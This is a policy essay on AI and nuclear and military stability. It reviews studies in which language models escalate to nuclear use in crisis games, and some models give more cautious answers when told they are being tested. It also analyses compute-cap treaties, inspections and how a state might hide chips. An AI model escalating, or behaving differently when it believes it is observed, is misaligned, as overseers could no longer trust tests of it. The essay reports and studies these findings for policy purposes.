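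This works only if the two systems fail independently. If one program processes both feeds and the fault is in that program, the second report adds nothing, and the chance is still 1 per cent. The faults in 1979 and 1980 were of this kind, because they were in the computers between the sensors and the screens. Combining data with AI therefore carries a risk that depends little on how intelligent the AI is. Many sources may appear to agree when the apparent agreement comes from a single program.

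### Payne's crisis games

War planners are also starting to use AI for advice. The best-known test of the advice it might give in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

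One state has better technology and more warheads, and the other has the larger army. Every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces what it intends to do, and chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Both models choose at the same time.

The actions form a ladder of 30 steps, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn drew up in the 1960s. The models receive the descriptions but not the numbers.

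| Value | Steps | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | 1 | Return to the starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear signals, a demonstration and a threat |
| 450 | 1 | Limited nuclear use |
| 575 and 725 | 2 | Larger nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
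| 1000 | 1 | Strategic nuclear war |

The side that acts more forcefully gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Each time a model takes a nuclear step, even a signal, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident will push its action one to three steps higher. Only that model is told that the escalation was accidental.

News reports disagreed about whether the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games or only threatened to. The paper gives 95 per cent for both. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The paper also reports that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use", but this counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95%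 of simulated crises* (2026) repeats both figures, which probably added to the confusion.

Claude reached 450 or above in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on cities.

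No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The opponent backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached 450 or above only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it reached 450 or above every time and won three quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

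### Different models and different prompts

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two similar studies from 2024, which used models now long out of date. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario changed what the models did.

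Jensen and colleagues then tested eight newer models with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises, and each model answered every version of each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model selected the use of nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and the threat to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

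GPT-5.2 was one of those eight models, and also one of nine in Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Touchent's models advised the only side with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game. Launching won immediately and nobody could retaliate. The same model behaved very differently in the three studies:

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
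| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options, no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game in which force gains territory | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | The same game with a fixed last turn | Reached 450 or above in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last round, launching always wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a whole game offers many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. But the differences are far too large for that alone to explain. GPT-5.2 seems to have no fixed attitude to nuclear weapons, and its behavior depends mostly on the rules and on the goal the prompt gives it.

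Small changes of wording can matter as much. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when its side was already winning, launched 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while the rate was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. In the Greenland game in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and appeals to norms reduced escalation.

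Even telling a model that it is being tested changes its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a full-scale war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 21 to 7, and every model's average fell. The sentence also changed which factor affected the answers most: the chance of success for 17 of the models without it, and civilian casualties for 12 with it. A defence ministry that tests a model before buying it may therefore see more cautious answers than its officers will get when they use it.

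Fewer studies compare models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students who were given the same briefings and choices in four simulations, none of them nuclear. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The second-round result is roughly what random picking would produce, since each choice had three to six options. This does not show that the models chose badly, because another group of students might also have disagreed with the first. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round.

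### What the games are worth

Payne's results are not a reliable forecast of what AI would do with real missiles. The rules reward force, since the more forceful side gains territory, and threats of all-out attack count for more once a player has used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players are told, "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." The models also lose nothing of their own when they lose a game, and 21 games are too few to estimate reliably how often each model takes a given action.

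Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say such experiments produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. Models can seem much less aggressive under other rules. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in which the model had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, using material on doctrine, past crises and earlier wargames. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war. Keay points out that exercises with people had suggested the same thing, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the model had been given lessons from earlier wargames.

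No state is known to give a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he added that armed forces already use such models to advise people and will do so more as the models improve.

The games are more relevant to that use, because an adviser's answers should not depend on trivial details. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident answer and no sign that the next might be the opposite. Staff can easily guard against this in peacetime by asking the same question twenty times in different words, but they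 are less likely to do so while missiles are in the air.

Human advisers also disagree, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. But a president who hears two generals disagree at least knows that the question is hard.

Deadlines are also a worry, because a real nuclear warning comes with one. If a model becomes more willing to escalate when time is running out, tests without a time limit will miss the behaviour that matters most. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from one model in a few games, which is reason to test for it but not to assume it is general.

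### How AI could help

The best case for AI is in warning. The satellites of 1983 mistook sunlight for rocket exhaust, and AI is good at recognising such patterns if it has seen enough examples. It could also have compared data from every sensor within seconds and reported that the radars had detected nothing. In the example above, cutting the error rate by nine tenths would prevent nine in ten false alarms, a large gain as long as the officers remain sceptical of the rest.

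An AI warning system would learn mostly from test launches, simulations and ordinary days, because there are no real attacks to learn from. Its remaining errors would probably come from situations nobody had thought to include. An enemy might create some of these situations on purpose. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could give an adversary new ways to threaten command and control.

Faster warning could also give leaders more time, if their forces do not use the minutes saved to fire sooner. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and detecting it, assessing it and briefing the president takes 15. If AI cut those 15 minutes to 5, the president would have 25 minutes to decide instead of 15, and could use the extra 10 to telephone Belmar or wait for data from the radars.

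A state with a secure second-strike capability can wait even longer, to see whether anything explodes. Protecting its submarines therefore probably reduces the pressure on its leaders more than any software improvement would.

Rendall and colleagues allow that AI might make more rational decisions about nuclear weapons than people do. Future systems may, but a model whose answer changes with the language it reasons in is not a good candidate for making them. Keay more modestly suggests that planners use AI to explore thousands of ways a crisis might develop, long before one happens, with people still making all the decisions. Mistakes would matter less in that role because staff would have months to find them.

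The choice governments now face is mostly about how to connect AI to the warning system. Arden could run it beside the existing sensors and screens, as one more source for officers to compare with the others. Whether or not the AI had recognised the sunlight on the clouds, a sceptical officer would still have had the other sources to check. Arden could instead use AI to replace the separate screens with a single picture. That would be quicker to read and probably right more often, but when it was wrong, the officers would need another way to reach the radar operators.

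## Designing limits on compute and laboratories

Arden attacked Belmar's data centres because it expected to fall hopelessly behind within a year and saw no other way to prevent it. A limit on compute or laboratories should therefore aim to keep states from fearing that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. This goal is narrower than stopping AI progress, and it does not require the two sides to be equal. Arden could live with a stronger Belmar if it knew it would notice a dash for dominance in time to respond.

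Breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to gain a dangerous advantage. An agreement works only if breakout takes longer than the other side needs to detect the breach and respond.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and a technical body would run inspections. It borrows from the same nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher and colleagues mainly want to stop AI from escaping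 human control, perhaps by halting progress for decades, but much of what they propose would also serve the narrower goal of preventing a war.

### What to cap

A limit on training compute is the easiest to define. Developers measure compute in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 but within these limits would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

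A training cap still lets states keep their chips, though. A state with a million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could obey the cap for years and then exceed it in 42 minutes.

A cap on chip stocks would lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues think a state might need a decade or more to break out if everyone dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. They rejected this option because the world would lose the AI services it already uses. Their draft instead allows limits on yearly chip production but does not cap the total.

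Automated AI research was Arden's real fear, and it is the hardest of the three to cap. Research agents are already trained models that run on the same chips as chatbots. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether anyone is training a new model than to check what existing models are working on. In 2025 they could largely set this problem aside, because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The problem is harder to set aside now that AI speeds up AI research.

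The draft would ban research on better training methods and more efficient chips, and enforce the ban mainly by monitoring researchers. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably essential, and inspectors could interview them and track where they work. This method becomes less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because there are fewer people to interview.

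The number of chips is probably the most important thing to limit for preventing war. It largely determines how long breakout takes, and it restricts automated research, since 10,000 copies of an AI researcher need chips to run on.

### Where to set the cap

A cap of 10^24 operations is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three times as many to train its V3 model in 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They point out that the naval powers also accepted limits below what they already had when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged them to scrap dozens of large warships.

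A low cap also leaves a margin of safety if inspectors miss a violation. Suppose a decisive lead would require a run of 10^27 operations, though nobody knows the real figure or whether there is one. If Belmar hides 1,000 chips for a year, it can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is 13 times the cap but only about an eightieth of the amount needed. If the cap were 5 × 10^26, Belmar could legally perform half the required operations in a single run.

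The disadvantage of the cap is that companies would have to stop building models like the ones they now sell, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to ask this of them. The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improve. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) suggests that chips report their use directly to an international agency, which could lower the cap when necessary.

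### How often inspectors must look

The time a run takes is the number of operations divided by what the chips can do each second. For 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

A million chips would finish in 29 days. The assumed speed is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in practice.

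Inspectors have to discover the run early enough for governments to stop it. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself and one day to open a suspect site. Suppose governments need another two weeks to agree on a response and carry it out, so the whole process takes 20 days. In the worst case, Belmar starts the run just after the inspectors leave. They must then return within 270 days if Belmar has 100,000 chips, or within 9 days if it has a million.

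This assumes that a visit always exposes a forbidden run. If each visit has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, inspectors need to make five visits within the same period to have a 97 per cent chance of catching the run.

| Chips | Length of run | Longest gap between perfect visits | Longest gap if each visit catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 270 days | 54 days |
| 300,000 | 96 days | 76 days | 15 days |
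| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 9 days | Under 2 days |

These figures overstate the time inspectors would have. A model that has completed nine tenths of its training may be nearly as good as a finished one. If the others have to stop the run by the halfway point, they have only 14.5 days in the million-chip case. They need 20 days to respond, so no schedule of visits would give them enough time. Scher and colleagues also assume faster chips, at about 10^15 operations a second, because developers can train with less precise arithmetic. A million of those chips would finish the run in 12 days.

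Occasional visits are therefore adequate for modest numbers of chips but not for the largest data centres. The draft requires continuous monitoring of those centres, but they also need a much faster response, which it does not guarantee. Splitting the chips up would also help, because ten separate groups of 100,000 would each need 290 days, as long as nobody could link them for a single run. The risk of such linking is one reason the draft bans research on training across many sites.

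### Finding hidden chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Members would list the location, type and number of the chips, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

A state that wanted to cheat would leave some chips off the list. How much this matters depends on how many it could hide in one place:

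| Hidden chips | Time to perform 10^27 operations | Scher and colleagues' view of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 8 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 79 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 790 years | Probably quite difficult |

This is the best argument that a compute cap could work. The sites that are hard to find are far too slow to be dangerous, at least with current methods. (They are fast enough to break the cap itself, since 1,000 chips can perform 10^24 operations in a month.)

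Large sites are easy to find because of their size, heat and power lines. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before any cooling. But somebody could hide them in a building that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted one. They also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000, collected in one place, would be enough for the 290-day run.

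The draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. If American intelligence listed 60 suspicious buildings in China, inspectors would reach each one about once every three years. They would have to rely on satellites, sales records and informants to decide where to go, and the draft offers asylum to informants and their families.

### Checking what the declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from ordinary use. Operators could declare what each group of chips is doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would add a further check. Inspectors could also require slow connections between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow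 connections would allow a chatbot but not a large training run. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Chips that reported their own use would be less intrusive, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a state trying to cheat in secret, and they knew of no significant progress since. Patell and Guest cite a similar estimate of "several years" for hardware that could prevent AI systems from having particular abilities.

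Inspection also exposes secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that adequate inspection would reveal a state's military and economic secrets. They would prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that made military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware. That might help with rules for armed forces, but it would not have shown Arden's cabinet what Belmar's laboratory was building.

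The dead zone is a bigger problem for some inspections than for others. Counting chips and measuring their power use reveals fairly little. To get a training run approved under the draft, companies and armies would have to show foreign inspectors all the code and give them supervised access to all the data, which they would resist much more. A treaty meant only to prevent a sudden lead could start with counting chips.

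### What follows a breach

If an accused state's explanation does not satisfy the others, the draft's Executive Council can order an inspection, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Members promise in advance not to treat them as aggression and not to retaliate.

The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases its surprise inspections, has a better rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. (In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for one, so a good rule is no guarantee that anybody will use it.)

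If Belmar cheated and then vetoed the inspection, Arden's only remaining option would be Protective Actions, which would again mean firing missiles at data centres. The treaty would now make that attack lawful, but Belmar might well fire back anyway.

Milder and faster responses would be more useful for preventing war. Arden could have the right to resume its own training on the day Belmar refused an inspection. Each side could keep some of its chips in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. Chips could also carry locks that disable them without regular approval from several governments. Scher and colleagues mention the last two as optional extras, but they deserve a more central place because they could deprive a violator of chips without anyone bombing a data centre. However, the locks would need better hardware security than exists now, and a government that could switch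 off its rival's AI might be tempted to do so in an unrelated war.

A state can also leave the agreement. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters. But a state with a million chips could expel the inspectors and finish the 10^27 run about a month after giving notice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

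### Whether counting suits AI at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. They point out that one model can do legal work, help criminals write fraudulent emails and assist biologists on the same day, while nothing that an inspector could count has changed. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote most of the section containing this argument.)

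This objection is strong against limits on what models do but weaker against limits on how developers make them. An inspector can count chips without knowing whether they are writing legal briefs. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which requires someone to track where they go. They have good evidence that these controls are working badly. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to access such chips through cloud services. A treaty would face the same evasion, but its inspectors could enter Chinese data centres, which American export officials generally cannot do.

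They also argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side ignored it. China is behind in leading models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. The worry about cheating is reasonable, so a cap without intrusive inspection would be worthless to Washington. A smaller lead would hurt the United States, but the chance to catch up is what would give China a reason to sign.

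Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to go as fast as possible while holding China back. If this succeeded, it would produce the sudden shift in power that gives the weaker side a reason to attack. They seem willing to take that risk because they consider China's aims incompatible with American ones whatever happens in AI.

### Relying on the threat of sabotage

Other approaches try to remove the motive for an attack without imposing a cap. Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe's is useful for sorting them. A state that fears an attack on its AI programme can use denial (protecting the programme so that an attack would fail), punishment (threatening to retaliate) or inducement (making peace more attractive, for example through transparency or shared technology).

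Under MAIM, the lagging state does the denying instead, by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, and the leader is supposed to leave its data centres vulnerable. Arden would not need a war if it could always stop Belmar by lesser means, and Belmar would not try to pull ahead if it expected to be stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already close to this situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

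*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is among the critiques, and Mazarr summarises the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

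They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose Belmar values dominance at 0.9 and an even split with Arden at 0.5. If sabotage returns it to the even split, Belmar has nothing to lose by trying, however likely Arden is to stop it. If sabotage leaves Belmar with 0.3, it will hold back only if it expects sabotage to succeed more than two-thirds of the time.

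*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM, arguing that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without the proposal. It adds that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

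Hendrycks and Khoja also propose a red line at the point where AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They argue that the line need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

The comparison with the power grid offers little reassurance, because everybody would know if the grid went down. A laboratory that moves from 95 per cent automated research to 100 per cent might look the same from outside, and its own managers might disagree about when it happened. Delaney adds that the leader could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could allow earlier and clearer red lines. This is plausible, but the stable version of MAIM would then need much of the same verification as a treaty.

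Delaney puts the chance that threats or acts of sabotage will delay AI by at least six months at about 25 per cent. He also thinks a lasting balance would depend on verification, since each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first. Whether sabotage would remain limited is a separate and important question.

### Promising not to use a lead

Restraint, meaning a believable American promise not to use an AI lead to threaten rivals' survival, is a form of inducement. Patell and Guest identify two main difficulties with it. AI could make today's penalties trivial, which they call the power-shift problem, and leaders or their aims may change, which they call the type-shift problem.

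The United States could not prove its good faith by spending a great deal of money, because an aggressive government would have even more reason to pay than a peaceful one. It would gain more from delaying an attack until its lead was secure.

A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. In the bargaining example, Belmar would gain 0.4 by taking 0.9 of the total instead of half, so its deposit would have to be worth more than 0.4. But if AI made the total ten times larger, Belmar would gain 4, which is four times everything the two countries have to divide today, so no deposit it could make now would be large enough.

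Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it impossible to use the lead in this way. For instance, developers could build AI systems that refused to help overthrow another country. But current models do not refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train the refusals out of it. A system with this safeguard might also help to design a successor without it. Rivals would also have to believe that no secret model lacked the safeguard, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States.

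Restraint is therefore not a way to avoid inspections, though it could be a useful addition to them.

### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout is a plan to withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race. It relies mostly on denial but would also make the AI industry more resilient. It would not try to slow the race.

Mazarr proposes a related strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium", which adds inducement. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make its data centres, infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr bases the strategy on the secure second strike of the Cold War. He argues that MAIM gets this backwards by making the first strike a permanent part of the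 system.

Resilience appeals mainly because a country can begin alone, without trusting its rival or inspecting anything. It also helps if a treaty fails. But it depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, which would give defenders time to adapt. If AI began to do a decade of research in a year, defences built against last year's weapons might be of little use. And if both countries invest to avoid falling behind, they may find it hard to tell this from a race.

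Punishment has a smaller role in all of these proposals. Mazarr wants an attacker to expect retaliation, but the draft treaty calls for states to accept Protective Actions without retaliating. A country that joined the treaty would have to decide whether its threat to retaliate for an attack on its data centres still applied.

### Comparing the weak points

| Approach | If a rival hides compute | Does it freeze a lead? | Does it reveal targets? | Can others see the red line? |
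|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Fails if the hidden sites are large | Yes, unless it also evens out breakout times | Yes | Mostly, because chips are countable |
| MAIM | Fails, because nobody can sabotage what they cannot find | It may hold the leader back until others catch up | Yes, deliberately | Hardly |
| Restraint | Guarantees about AI systems fail | No, the lead can keep growing | Somewhat, if rivals track compute | Only once the leader breaks its promise |
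| Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium | Still useful | No, the race continues | No | They do not need one |

A frozen lead is less dangerous than a growing one, because the weaker side no longer has to act before the gap widens. But the same cap can give two countries very different breakout times. If Belmar has a million chips and Arden has 100,000, Belmar can finish the 10^27 run in 29 days and Arden needs 290. Arden would have 9 days to catch Belmar cheating, while Belmar would have nearly nine months to catch Arden. Belmar could correct the imbalance by keeping 900,000 of its chips abroad, or by using connections between them that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them, though it would presumably want something in return.

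Inspections could reveal targets, but this danger is easy to overstate. A rival would learn from the draft's register where every significant cluster was, and Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. But satellites can already find the largest data centres, which are the ones most worth attacking. The register would mainly add small sites, and destroying those would achieve little. Inspectors who spent months inside a large data centre would learn more that an attacker could use, which is a good reason to use sealed instruments where they are reliable enough.

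Mazarr's plan to conceal and disperse data centres also conflicts with the draft treaty, which would gather chips into declared data centres. A government that wants to keep both options open can start by protecting its power grid, hospitals and military networks, since this does not make its chips harder to count. If it starts by hiding data centres, it will later have to convince its rival that it has declared them all.

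## Designing restrictions on military use

No limit on chips would have saved the sailors on Belmar's launch ship. To prevent a battle like that, restrictions on military use should ensure that when there is an accident or a false alarm, a person has the time and authority to stop it from escalating.

Most campaigns against autonomous weapons aim instead to protect civilians and keep somebody accountable for each death. The two aims overlap, but every target in the strait was military, so Arden's battery would still have fired on the ship even if it had perfectly avoided harming civilians.

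Anyone drafting a restriction has to settle which decisions it covers, what the human has to do, whether the rule is legally binding, and how others could check compliance. It is best to take these in order, since nobody can check for "human involvement" until the rule defines it.

### Which decisions the promises cover

The narrowest promises concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a promise that covers only the final choice.

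An earlier American text went further. The first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in February 2023, called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" would have covered the warning officers too. The revised version of November 2023 left out the nuclear clause. Nearly sixty states have endorsed that version, but China and Russia have not. Among other things, it asks endorsing states to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

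In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep AI in nuclear command and control under human oversight. The United States and Russia voted against it.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the separate accounts that the Chinese and American governments published after Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which is too broad to specify any restriction. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

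Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

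These quotations are one side's spoken summary, taken from a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which quotes no Chinese official. Before relying on the agreement, a government would need to know what Beijing thinks it agreed to, although China's statement in September is at least compatible with Bessent's version.

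### The Shenzhen wording in four cases

Bessent's sentences could leave a loophole if used as a rule, even though they sound clear. A lawyer for Belmar could argue that the simple program in its drones is not "SI." A rule should cover any software that selects targets or fires at them, however simple.

Suppose an Arden captain launches 200 armed drones with orders to keep Belmar's boats out of the strait for six hours. A human is involved in the launch, but the drones then choose every target. The word "major" in the rule does not help, because each shot is small. In the original battle, the drones began by sinking one uncrewed boat. Nothing in the strait was clearly major until the battery hit a ship with 140 people aboard, and by then it was too late to apply the rule.

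**A cyber operation.** An officer approves an attack on the computers of one naval base. The software spreads further than anyone expected and cuts off a city's electricity. Again a person launched the operation, but nobody chose the major part of it, which came later. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers cyber operations by intelligence agencies, which may not count as military.

If software proposes 80 targets and an officer approves them all in four minutes, or three seconds each, the process satisfies every version of Bessent's wording. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked as a target, though the Israeli army disputed the account. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to check 80 targets, and 20 officers need 20 minutes. An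 armed force that wants proper checks has to review fewer targets, use more staff or take more time.

A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour reaches a ship 40 seconds after being detected 10 kilometres away. A rule requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would forbid the ship to defend itself automatically. A rule covering only "major" actions would presumably allow it, and is better in this case because shooting down a missile usually kills nobody. But if the software mistook an airliner for a missile, shooting it down would certainly be a major action, and nobody would know until afterwards that the rule had applied.

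| Case | Does it satisfy the Shenzhen wording? | Could a person really stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | Yes, if ordering the patrol counts | Only if the captain can recall the drones in time |
| Cyber operation | Yes, if approving the first step counts | Only if the software stops at set limits |
| Target list | Yes | Hardly, at three seconds a target |
| Missile defence | No under "any", probably yes under "major" | Not at short range |

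"Major" is therefore a poor test for which decisions to cover, because it depends on how an action turns out, and the rule has to apply before anyone knows that. The weapon's intended target is a better test. Software can misidentify targets too, but an officer can specify them in an order.

### What the person has to do

UN negotiators have produced much more careful wording than Bessent's. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a working draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which it characterises as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and went on to list what this should involve:

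- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system may make by itself
- no significant changes by the system to its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and military targets only

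The draft also called for understandable controls, realistic testing, and measures against automation bias. Several of its provisions would have helped in the strait. For example, a limit on the number of attacks stops two automated forces from retaliating against each other indefinitely.

But the draft has two gaps if the aim is to prevent a war that nobody chose. It covers only weapons that act without an operator, so it would not apply to the officer with 80 targets, or to the chatbot that reportedly misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo this spring, since people made the decisions.

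The other gap comes from the law the draft builds on. International humanitarian law governs how states fight and has little bearing on whether a fight should start. Once an armed conflict exists, a warship is a lawful target. Arden's battery fired at a military object within a defined area, under standing orders from a responsible chain of command.

A rule against accidental war could look more like this:

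1. Software may fire without approval at incoming missiles and shells, and a set number of times at uncrewed craft that attack.
2. Before any weapon fires at a crewed ship or aircraft, or at another state's territory, an officer must approve that particular attack.
3. The officer must have evidence from at least one source that the recommending software did not process.
4. The officer may refuse without asking anyone. If no answer comes, the weapon holds its fire.
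5. The rule applies until the head of government lifts it.

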